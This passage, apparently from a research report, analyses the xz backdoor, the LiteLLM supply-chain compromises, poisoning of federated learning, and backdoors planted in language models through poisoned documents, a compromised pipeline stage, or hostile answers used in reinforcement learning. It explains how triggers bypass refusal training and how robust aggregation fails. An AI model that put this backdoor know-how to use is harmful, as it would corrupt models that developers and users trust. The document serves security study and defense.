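On February 24, 2024, Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor that would have given an attacker control of certain Linux computers. A revised version followed on March 9. Tan and several apparently invented users urged the makers of Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu, three popular versions of Linux, to adopt it. By late March it had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora.

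Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his test installations of Debian used too much processor time. He traced the problem to xz and privately alerted Debian on March 28. Debian withdrew the new version of xz the same day. On March 29 he published his warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), on a public security mailing list.

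Supporters of open source have long argued that it is secure because many readers catch flaws. In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The xz case counts partly against this. The backdoor was public for 33 days, and Freund found it because his computer was slow, not by reading the code. Reading might not have been enough anyway. According to Collin's statement on the website of Tukaani, the project that publishes xz, the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the repository, the public store where people read and discuss a project's code. It was only in the packages that Tan had built and signed, so users, like Bybit's signers, received something different from what they could inspect.

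Other people had noticed symptoms before Freund did. In early March, errors appeared in Red Hat's versions of Linux, and Tan published a supposed fix. People who find a flaw normally report it to the maintainers, but that doesn't help if a maintainer introduced it. Freund instead reported it to Debian and a private list of Linux distributors, which Tan did not control.

In other ways the case supports the claim. Freund needed nobody's permission to investigate. If xz had been a closed program, he could still have measured the slow logins, but tracing the cause would have been much harder, and he would have had to rely on the seller to act. Code has an advantage over open weights, because people can read it once they know where to look. Developers of another program, who knew nothing about the backdoor, had also approved a simplification on March 5 that would apparently have defeated it in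 later versions.

So openness made the backdoor easy to confirm once somebody suspected it, but did not ensure that anybody would suspect it. We cannot tell from one lucky discovery how many backdoors remain hidden.

Collin had kept control of the project's main website and domain name, which helped him take xz back from Tan. He published clean releases on May 29.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

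LiteLLM is a library that lets a program send requests to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies in the same format. In March 2026, NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) put its downloads at 95 million in a month. An organization may use LiteLLM to avoid depending on a single AI company, but it then depends on LiteLLM, which often handles the organization's access keys for all the AI companies it uses.

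The company BerriAI employs LiteLLM's main developers. Attackers probably reached the company through Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM used to find security flaws. Trend Micro points out that scanners are valuable targets because they need permission to read almost everything around them. In late February, somebody stole one of Trivy's credentials, which let its holder act as an authorized user. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.

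*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), identified three choices that had left the company exposed. LiteLLM ran every step of testing and publishing in one shared environment. Its publishing credentials did not expire, and any step could read them. It also installed Trivy without specifying a version it had checked. As a result, Trivy, which LiteLLM used only to inspect its software, could obtain the credentials to release it.

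Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* treats this explanation as a working hypothesis, because LiteLLM's tests used a clean version of Trivy in the logs it sampled. The credential might have leaked from a developer's computer or another automated job that used a malicious copy. The package index that distributed LiteLLM also attributes the leak to Trivy, so the scanner is the likely source, though the exact route is uncertain.

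On March 24, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python programmers get their software. Both versions stole passwords and access keys. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, so the project's public code contained nothing suspicious.

A fault in the malware exposed it by crashing a computer at FutureSearch, an AI company, where an engineer investigated with Claude's help. The malicious package had arrived as a component of another tool, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Another user, dot_treo, reported the attack on the forum Hacker News in *Tell HN* after a laptop ran out of memory.

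LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload until PyPI blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI ran the index and blocked the downloads itself, and because a 40-minute window would have ended at 11:19 UTC, half an hour before FutureSearch's public warning.

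In those two and a half hours, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM's usual rate was around 1,700 a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

### The attempt to bury the warning

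FutureSearch's warning appeared at 11:48 UTC on LiteLLM's page on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. About an hour later, dozens of accounts began posting messages such as "Thanks, that helped!" under it. At 12:49, the hijacked account of LiteLLM's chief executive closed the discussion.

Boost Security checked the reports of automated comments by downloading the whole discussion. Of the 334 comments, 293 were generic messages from 123 accounts that repeated the same eight phrases. At least 72% of these accounts had also posted in a similar flood of comments after the attack on Trivy. This is strong evidence of a coordinated attempt to bury the warning.

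Many of the accounts belonged to real developers, and 42% were more than six years old. Boost Security thinks the attackers had stolen access to them. A website that screens out fake accounts by checking their age and history would have let most of these through.

But the attackers controlled only one of the places where people could raise an alarm. PyPI had received its first report before the flood began, and 13 users reported the malware there. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the Hacker News discussion opened at 12:36, and the attackers could not close it. PyPI blocked the malicious versions at about 13:11. Later that day, Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, relayed the warning to the mailing list where Freund had announced the xz backdoor.

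### How one capture led to the next

LiteLLM was one victim in a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs lists Trivy, the JavaScript package index npm, Aqua's internal code and the security company Checkmarx as earlier victims, and the telephone software Telnyx as a victim three days after LiteLLM. The journalist Andy Greenberg, quoted by Krebs (2026) in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, described a cycle in which a malicious tool stole credentials from the programmers who used it, letting the group capture tools that some of those programmers published.

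These projects used one another's software, and each capture made the next one easier, even though their separate owners and maintainers made them look independent. Otto (2026) reported in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* that the campaign had compromised more than 1,000 organizations. In August, an investigation by the security company CloudSEK produced a higher estimate of 2,500, but CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) describes the automated systems it counted as potentially exposed, which doesn't confirm that anything was stolen from them.

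The attack on LiteLLM in March spread faster because automatic updates installed the malicious version on many systems before anyone had examined it. The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, because the image specified exact versions of its components.

The same wide use also led to the attack's discovery within about an hour. FutureSearch and dot_treo independently found it on their own computers, and neither had to go through LiteLLM to warn others. Several security companies then investigated different parts of the attack and shared their findings. But people noticed both the xz and LiteLLM attacks because the attackers' software slowed down or crashed computers, so more careful attackers might have stayed hidden for much longer.

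### Two approvals from one attacker

The table gives a judgment on whether four common remedies would have protected users from the attacks on xz and LiteLLM, including a second attack on LiteLLM in October 2026.

| Remedy | xz, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person approves each release | Only if Collin had noticed the backdoor | Only if direct uploads had needed approval too | No |
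| Publishing credentials expire quickly | No | Probably | No |
| Somebody compares each package with the public code | Possibly | Yes | Probably |
| Users wait three days before updating | No | Yes | Yes |

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process so that an engineer normally had to start each release and an account tied to a physical device in the company's office had to approve it. But on October 21, an attacker published a malicious version through the company's own release process. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

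*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the company's own account of the attack. In May, the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. It noticed the mistake and removed the key from view, but never canceled it. In October, the attacker used the key to obtain the GitHub credential of the organization's owner, and then the credentials of two engineers.

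That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so that it could publish more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen credential to start the release and another to approve it. As at Ronin, one attacker held all the approvals the rule required.

The stricter rule might not have stopped the attack either, because the owner's credential was enough to switch it off. Suppose an owner and two engineers each have an independent 10% chance of losing their credentials to an attacker. If any two of the three must approve a release, the chance of capture is 2.8%. If the owner can override the rule, the attacker needs either the owner or both engineers, and the chance becomes

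0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109

or 10.9%, slightly worse than having the owner alone. A two-person rule protects a release only if changing the rule also takes two people. Term Finance's seven-day delay failed for a similar reason.

Approval rules can still make an attack easier to notice. Wang thinks the attacker used the engineers' credentials because an override by the owner would have stood out in the company's records. But such records help only if somebody reads them. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports signs of the attacker in LiteLLM's repository from 11 days before the release.

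At xz, only Collin could have given the second approval, and he had come to trust Tan. Cox thinks Collin probably accepted one of Tan's changes in February 2024 without noticing a deliberate error in it. A project with only one maintainer has nobody to give a second approval.

### Expiring credentials and comparable packages

PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that gives a project a publishing credential that soon expires. A thief would have to use it almost immediately, whereas the credential stolen from LiteLLM in March would have worked until someone canceled it. LiteLLM adopted the system after that attack, but it made no difference in October because the attacker controlled the process that was allowed to publish. Tan was also allowed to publish, so expiring credentials would not have protected xz.

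Reproducible builds address the gap between the code that people read and the package that they install. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same code gets exactly the same package. Independent people can then build the package themselves, and if their copy differs from the published one, something is wrong. (Tan's second contribution to xz, in November 2021, was an apparent repair to its reproducible builds.)

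Comparing a package with the public code can be useful even without an exact match. In March it would have exposed the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which had no counterpart in the repository. The company later compared 20 earlier releases with the repository and found that they all matched. In October the attacker redirected the release process to a different repository, so a comparison with the official one should have revealed the change. But an attacker with the owner's powers could have altered the official code too.

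Comparing xz's release package with its repository might have been less conclusive. Release packages routinely contained files that were missing from the repository, so an extra file would not have looked strange. After the discovery, Arch Linux began building xz directly from the repository, which ensures that people can read the code they run but still relies on somebody reading it.

### Waiting before updating

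PyPI also advises programmers to set their tools to ignore any package published in the last few days, so others have time to find malware. A three-day wait would have protected users from both attacks on LiteLLM and the attack on Telnyx, since PyPI blocked each malicious version within four hours. Three days would have been too short for xz, but the slow release schedules of the main Linux editions protected their users in the same way.

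If everyone waited three days to install new packages, nobody's computer would crash on the first day. Protection would then depend on researchers who scan new packages and the few users who still install them early. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends making an exception for them.

Published fixes can also help attackers, as when GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox fixes. For this reason, LiteLLM (2026) announced on October 27 that it would release fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before making them public. Users with access get a head start, but the company decides who they are, and everyone else has to trust it for longer without seeing what it has changed. The plan gives up part of the openness that let Freund investigate xz.

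### Paying maintainers, and the people who clean up

Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes Collin as a "lone unpaid engineer." Money might have given him more time or paid for a colleague he had met. It would also have weakened the argument that he owed the project to whichever volunteer offered to take it over. But LiteLLM had paid staff throughout and a director of security by October, and attackers still captured its releases twice in seven months. Neither case shows what more funding would have done, so the benefit of paying maintainers is plausible but unproven.

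The case for paying the people who run shared indexes is stronger, because their work protects the users of every package. One such index, PyPI, gains 700 to 800 new projects each day. The two security specialists who worked with LiteLLM in March held jobs that depended on outside funding from Alpha-Omega.

PyPI has also begun to distribute the power to stop a release. It gives extra weight to malware reports from a pool of trusted people, and enough of these reports trigger an automatic block. PyPI stopped the malicious version of Telnyx this way. The block came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, which was slower than for LiteLLM three days earlier, but no staff member had to make the decision.

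LiteLLM had no such arrangement for its container images in October. PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23 UTC, but the malicious images stayed available for almost another hour while the company woke the people who had permission to remove them.

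## Federated learning: poisoned contributions from many devices

Federated learning can train a model on contributions from millions of devices, mostly phones whose owners never notice. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses: predicting the next word in Google's keyboard app Gboard, personalizing Apple's assistant Siri, and rating the credit of small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank. Companies adopted the method mainly for privacy, because people's messages and records stay on their own devices. Whether it also protects a model from capture depends largely on how a central server combines the contributions.

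### One round of training

The server holds the current model, θ. At the start of a round, it picks some of the available devices, from a few dozen to a few thousand, and sends each one a copy. Each device trains its copy briefly on its own data and sends back only an update, Δ, which lists the changes to the model's weights. The server then averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

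θ(new) = θ + s₁Δ₁ + s₂Δ₂ + … + sₙΔₙ

Here, s is a device's share of the data used in the round, so a phone with 300 of the round's 3,000 examples counts for 10%. The server sends the new model to another selection of devices and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. Covenant AI's contributors trained their language model in nearly the same way, but with data-center processors instead of phones.

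Banks and hospitals can also train a model together. These groups have at most about a hundred participants, and all of them usually take part in every round.

### Why one report can outweigh nine

Suppose ten devices count equally, and each reports how much to change one of the model's weights. Nine report 1, and the tenth reports 91. The average is (9 × 1 + 91) / 10 = 10, ten times what the other nine reported. The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is still 1. A larger false report would move the average further, without limit, but leave the median at 1.

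*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if a server multiplies each update by a fixed number and adds the results, one participant can make the total come out as anything, provided they can send arbitrary updates and know what the others have sent. Giving some devices less weight doesn't help unless the server knows which one to ignore. If the server instead chooses the update closest to all the others, it can withstand one attacker but not two who cooperate.

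A plain average is therefore a 1-of-n rule, like one that lets any single maintainer release a program alone. An attacker who has hacked one device only has to wait until the server picks it.

### Rules that resist extreme updates

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the average, which they call robust aggregation. The table shows the results of applying some of them to the ten reports above. Its last column gives each rule's accuracy when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) measured this in an image-recognition test with 1,000 simulated devices whose data differed.

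| Rule | What the server does | Result for the ten reports | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Counts every update in full | 10 | 86.6% |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 1 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 1 | 86.6% |
| Size limit | Shrinks any update larger than a limit (here 2), then averages | 1.1 | 86.6% |
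| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbors | 1 | 46.9% |

These rules raise the number of devices an attacker needs. To control the median of ten reports, an attacker needs five of them. Blanchard and colleagues, who invented Krum, proved that it works if n is greater than 2f + 2, where n is the number of devices and f is the number of hostile ones, so with ten devices it can tolerate three hostile ones. A size limit has no such threshold. Each hostile device can move the average only a little, so the damage grows with the number of hostile devices.

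The median's reliability depends on how many hostile devices the server picks in the same round. Suppose 10% of a large population is hostile and the server picks ten devices at a time. The chance that at least five of them are hostile is 0.16% in any one round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is 56%. If the server picks 50 devices at a time, the chance that at least half are hostile in any of 500 rounds is less than one in a billion. With a plain average, larger rounds are more dangerous, because each one is more likely to include the single hostile device that an attacker needs.

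### The cost when honest devices differ

Robust aggregation can ignore honest updates because honest people have different data. Suppose four of ten phone owners write in Welsh and the other six never do. For a weight that helps to predict Welsh words, the four phones send an update of 1 and the six send 0. The average is 0.4, which would teach the model some Welsh, but the median is 0, so a server that uses the median teaches it none. The updates alone may not be enough for the server to tell an attacker from somebody who writes in an unusual language.

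Zhang and colleagues list the assumptions behind 17 defenses, ten of which assume that participants' data are statistically alike. The loss of accuracy varies widely between rules. In the table, Krum loses nearly half of the accuracy, probably because it keeps only one device's update and discards the rest. A variant that averages several of the updates Krum would favor reached 86.2%. The median lost only 2.4 points in that test, but in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), a model trained with the median reached only about 60% accuracy with 11 honest participants and one attacker. The trimmed mean withstood the attack, which completely disrupted training with a plain average.

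The best rule also depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who has hacked a device can send any update, while one who can only put false labels on its data has to let the normal software calculate the update. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that a plain average is the best possible defense against false labels if honest participants' data differ enough. False labels can do only limited harm to an average, whereas a robust rule also discards honest updates.

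Robust aggregation can also conflict with privacy. An update may reveal something about the data used to compute it, so some systems rely on secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. The server then cannot find the median or discard extreme updates. *Fast, Private, and Protected* proposes a way to recover from attacks without examining individual updates, which would let a system resist poisoning and keep updates private. Computation is also a concern, since Krum compares every update with every other, or about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 devices.

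Most developers have kept the simple average. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning and found that 11 offered no defense against poisoning.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

Attacks looked very effective in the early studies. According to the review by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a single attacker in one study made a model misclassify a chosen example every time. In another, a backdoor planted in a next-word predictor worked more than 90% of the time. Both attacks were on systems that combined participants' updates by plain averaging. Studies of attacks on a model's general accuracy usually simulated 50 to 100 participants, had all of them take part in every round, and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them.

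*Back to the Drawing Board* objects that nobody could control so many devices in a real system. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of them would be 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost more than $6 billion at the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap phone. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with frequent changes to the app. Someone who had hacked that many phones could make money more easily through bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for the share of devices with poisoned data, and 0.01% for hacked devices.

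The paper's experiments tested these shares on three tasks, with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated devices, of which 25 or 50 took part in each round. When the server simply averaged the updates, poisoned data on 0.1% of devices lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% in recognizing images and from 85.4% to 85.3% in classifying shoppers' purchases. Hacking 0.01% of devices lowered it to 82.9% for images and 76.4% for purchases. For the third task, reading handwriting, one part of the paper reports a ten-point fall from hacked devices and another reports a fall of about two points. When the server limited the size of updates, realistic attacks lowered accuracy by at most one point. Even with 1% of devices hostile, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. The paper concludes that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defenses that need few resources.

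That conclusion is convincing for systems that limit the size of updates, but less so for a plain average. A loss of nine points on the purchases task is large, and the paper itself says a loss of only a few points would matter to a company. The paper's measure of damage also makes the plain average look safer, because it compares the best accuracy the model reached at any time during training, with and without the attack. With 50 devices in a round and 0.01% of devices hacked, the server would pick a hacked device only about once in 200 rounds. The model could reach nearly its best accuracy before an attacker ruined it, and the measure would show little damage. The operator could restore an earlier copy, but only after noticing the problem.

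Large systems would also pick hacked devices more often. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that real rounds can include up to 5,000 devices. If 0.01% of devices were hacked, 39% of rounds that size would include at least one, which is enough to corrupt the result when the system takes a plain average of the devices' contributions.

Even the realistic shares amount to many phones. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at $25 each. A government might find that affordable, since the Drift attackers put up more than $1 million just to seem genuine. An attacker may not have to buy phones, since the paper mentions that they could compromise a popular app or a software component that many apps use. That would be a common-cause failure like the attacks on LiteLLM.

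Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which has an interest in the result because it makes Gboard. The paper tested attacks that make a model less accurate for everyone and did not test backdoors. A competitor might want to sabotage a model by lowering its accuracy, but an attacker who plants a backdoor gains some control over what the model does. The paper's reassuring results therefore do not cover backdoors, the kind of poisoning that comes closest to capture.

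### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

Chen and colleagues tested backdoors under conditions meant to resemble real use. They simulated 100 devices that differed in data, computing power and connections. In each round, the server picked ten at random and took a plain average of their updates. Between 1% and 10% of the devices were hostile. The researchers tried six known attacks on images, text and tables of records. They measured how often each backdoor worked over the last tenth of training, because a single measurement at the end might be unusually high or low.

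In idealized tests, with similar data and reliable devices, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In realistic tests, results varied widely. On one set of records, one attack worked consistently, while three others were much weaker regardless of how many devices were hostile. On another, an attack had a high success rate at one particular share of hostile devices, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, so an operator would probably have noticed. More hostile devices did not reliably make an attack stronger, but several attacks on images and text still had high success rates.

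These results support the complaint that early studies exaggerated the danger, but they also show that backdoors can survive realistic conditions, at least when the devices' contributions are combined with a plain average. Chen and colleagues left out their results on general accuracy, so their study does not confirm or overturn the main finding of *Back to the Drawing Board*. Their smallest share of hostile devices was also ten times the 2021 limit for poisoned data and a hundred times the limit for hacked devices.

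Other recent tests use even larger shares of hostile devices. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 devices, with 100 in each round, and tested an attack whose participants don't need to coordinate. Against a robust rule called SignGuard, the attack scored 22 on the paper's measure of damage when 5% of devices were hostile. At 20%, it scored 73, and the model was nearly unusable. On Gboard, however, even 5% would mean 50 million phones. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defenses in 2,040 different settings. The most damaging attacks differed between the two sets of images they used, so a defense that passes one test may fail another.

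The argument about millions of phones does not apply to a small group of banks or hospitals, because a single member may be a tenth of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect on such groups when at most a small percentage of the members' customers supplied it. They did not test a break-in at a member, because they thought an attacker was unlikely to get into a professionally run company and stay there long enough. That assumption looks less safe now that attackers have spent months inside Binance's systems.

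If somebody does capture a member, the damage depends heavily on the group's rule for combining contributions. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, one attacker in a group of 12 was enough to wreck a plain average. In *BRFID* (2026), the attacker was one of three participants training a system to detect computer intrusions. Each participant contributed 100 decision trees, small models that vote on every case. The attacker put false labels on up to 60% of its own data, but the 200 honest trees outvoted its 100, and accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of 99.96%. However, the attack was mild and the task was easy, and an attacker with two of the three participants would have had the majority.

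None of the 2025 or 2026 results described here overturns the 2021 finding about general accuracy in a very large system that limits the size of updates, but none confirms it at the same shares either. The newer results are much less reassuring about backdoors and small groups.

### 250 documents

Many people expect large training sets to be safe because a few bad contributions will get lost among the good ones. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study testing this in language models. A single developer trained each model, without federated learning, on the kind of text companies collect from the public internet, where anyone can publish.

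In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The larger models trained on much more text, as is normal, so the poisoned documents were a much smaller share of it.

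The poisoned documents' share of the training text made almost no difference. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

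Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviors. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply when the trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data in that training from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples were needed.

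The figure of 250 documents applies to simple backdoors in fairly small models, and other attacks may need many more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model tested. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behavior, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to produce by poisoning. The researchers also did not check whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that companies carry out before releasing a model, and earlier studies of this question were inconclusive. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

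### Does dilution make a model safer?

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, doubling the honest contributions doubles the number of poisoned ones needed. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, more honest contributions give no protection, and collecting more data may even help the attacker if it brings in more poisoned documents. Suppose one document in a million is poisoned. A collection of 100 million documents would contain 100 poisoned ones, too few for the attack to work in this study, but a collection of 250 million would contain 250, which was enough.

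The number of contributors is a poor measure of safety, because one person can write the 250 documents that the study's attack needed. A training set that accepts text from a million people without checking it follows a 1-of-n rule, meaning any one of them could poison it. However, an attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic thinks this was already the main obstacle, and that the study therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

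The results do not carry over directly to federated learning. The server averages a phone's update with many others, may limit the update's size, and may not pick the same phone again for a long time. But some evidence suggests that the number of hostile devices matters less than one might expect there too. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) simulated 5,600 devices and found only modest differences in how well existing backdoor attacks worked when the share of hostile devices rose from 0.1% to 1%, or from about 6 devices to 56. This is weak evidence, since the attacks might have been similarly ineffective at both levels. A backdoor is also harder to correct than an attack on general accuracy, because honest devices rarely see the trigger and so have little data that would counteract it.

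Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. In federated learning, the developer cannot inspect the data because they stay on people's phones. With secure aggregation, the server cannot examine individual updates either. The developer can still test the finished model, but may not know which trigger to look for.

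### The server remains in control

All these defenses depend on the server being run honestly. The company that runs it chooses the first model, picks the devices, sets the rule for combining updates and decides which model to release. Somebody who captured the server could ignore every update and send out their own model, without poisoning any phones. In the ordinary design, a phone cannot check that the model it receives came from the phones' updates.

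Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes a reliable server, and suggest running it on several machines that check one another. That would protect against a broken machine or a hacker who had broken into only one of them, but not against the company that owned them all. Shejwalkar and colleagues think that someone inside the company who could corrupt a tenth or more of an app's users could probably control the server as well, and so wouldn't need the users' phones.

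Robust aggregation gives the server's operator more power, because whoever sets the limits decides whose data count. FLTrust, one of the defenses that Zhang and colleagues describe, compares each update with one that the server calculates from a small set of trusted data, and gives less weight to updates that point in a different direction. It doesn't need an honest majority of devices, but it does depend on whoever chose the trusted data, much as Covenant's training run depended on the validator that selected updates.

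Federated learning therefore distributes contributions and leaves control with one company. Secure aggregation benefits the people who supply the data by limiting what that company can see, but it doesn't restrict how the company uses or changes the model. Users who object can stop contributing, but they have no vote on the next version and no key that could block it.

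## Language models trained in pieces by strangers

A phone can help train a keyboard's next-word predictor through federated learning because the whole model fits on the phone. The largest language models are too big to run on an ordinary contributor's machine, and training them takes even more memory. Strangers who want to train such a model together have to divide it, so each of them controls a part that the others depend on.

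### Copies and pipelines

In data parallelism, every participant holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text, as Covenant-72B's contributors did. In pipeline parallelism, the participants split one copy, each holding some of its layers. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. The participant with the first layers converts text into lists of numbers, runs them through those layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next participant. The last participant predicts the next word and measures the error. Correction signals, called gradients, then travel back along the chain, and each participant uses them to adjust its layers.

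If f₁ stands for the first participant's layers, f₂ for the second's and so on, a model in four stages calculates

prediction = f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(text))))

Large public projects combine the two methods. In Agora, a training system from the company Pluralis, each device holds one stage and several devices hold copies of the same stage, so training continues when somebody leaves, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?* *Agora* (2026) reports that the company's Pluralis-8B model had seven stages and trained for 40 days, ending on June 23, 2026. Pluralis trained an earlier model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors around the world.

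The largest attempt so far may be an early training run for a model with 100 billion weights, divided into 16 stages. In *Orion-100B*, the developer's own account, Cruz puts its speed at roughly 65% of an equivalent data center's. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, names several companies that have trained models over the internet but notes the approach has lagged in practice.

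### Nothing to average

When participants hold complete copies of the model, a server can use robust aggregation, which compares their updates and limits the influence of an extreme one. In a pipeline, each participant receives only the output of the previous stage, and nobody else has put the same text through the same layers, so the server has no other output to compare it with. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) explain in *SENTINEL* that robust aggregation therefore cannot protect the signals passed between stages. It can still help where several devices hold the same stage and average their weights.

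If a different party holds each stage, and one hostile party is enough to corrupt the model, the pipeline follows a 1-of-n rule, and dividing the model among more parties makes it less secure. For example, if an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each party, the chance of capturing at least one is 52% with seven stages and 81% with sixteen.

### A backdoor from a quarter of a model

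Earlier research had shown that an attacker controlling one stage could ruin a model, but the other participants would probably notice the model getting worse. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an attacker could also plant a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance.

Four participants each held one stage, a quarter of a finished model with one billion weights, and together they trained it further to answer questions about finance. The attacker held one of the middle stages, so the attacker could not choose the training examples or read the questions and answers, and saw only the numbers that passed between the stages.

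The attack worked anyway. The finished model responded safely to harmful requests 80% of the time, about as often as a model trained without an attacker, but only 6% of the time when the requests included a trigger word. Its performance on finance hardly changed, so the honest participants would have had little reason to suspect anything. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the attack either, because the data were clean.

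The researchers then trained the model further to refuse harmful requests, but the backdoor still worked on just over 60% of them. The same training removed a cruder version of the attack, so it has some value, but a developer could not rely on it.

The test involved a small model. The attacker also had the original model and knew exactly how the participants had divided it. Getting the model is easy, because people who train a model together need to have its weights. Ersoy and colleagues think an attacker could manage without knowing the division, but with more effort. They left defenses to later work. Only one participant held each stage in their setup. In a system like Agora, other devices would hold the same stage as the attacker, and their weights would dilute the attacker's changes. The paper does not show how much protection this would give.

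Ersoy and Blagoev, who led the research, work at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralized training. The result is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for their employer.

### Learning from strangers' answers

Participants can also help to train a model by exchanging written answers. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and a simple program gives an answer a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each score with the others for the same question:

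advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If three of twelve answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the correct answers and less likely to produce the wrong ones. Since each answer receives a single score, training reinforces everything in a correct answer, including parts that had nothing to do with getting it right.

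Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested what happens when some of the answers come from an attacker. In most of their experiments there were four participants, one of them hostile, and each trained its own model on everybody's answers. The attacker tried to teach the honest participants' models four bad habits:

- They learned to insert an irrelevant phrase almost every time, within about 40 rounds of training.
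- They learned a false piece of arithmetic, which appeared about 90% of the time.
- They learned to write programs that relied on outside code an attacker might control, in more than half of cases.
- They learned to give needlessly long answers, more than twice the normal length, which would make the model expensive to run.

The number of hostile participants the attack needed depended on how participants divided the questions. When everyone answered the same questions, the attack failed if only a very small share of participants were hostile. When each participant chose its own questions, a smaller hostile share did almost as well as a larger one, because the attacker supplied every answer to some questions and no honest answers competed with them.

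The researchers proposed two defenses. In one, which requires all participants to have the same model, each participant checks whether that model could plausibly have written every word of the answers they receive. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the outside code but not the false arithmetic, probably because the model sometimes made similar mistakes by itself.

Participants can also have another AI model judge each answer before training on it. The judge stopped the same two attacks, though the honest models picked up the false arithmetic at first and unlearned it later. Neither defense stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the model itself. A length limit would help, but it would have to suit the task.

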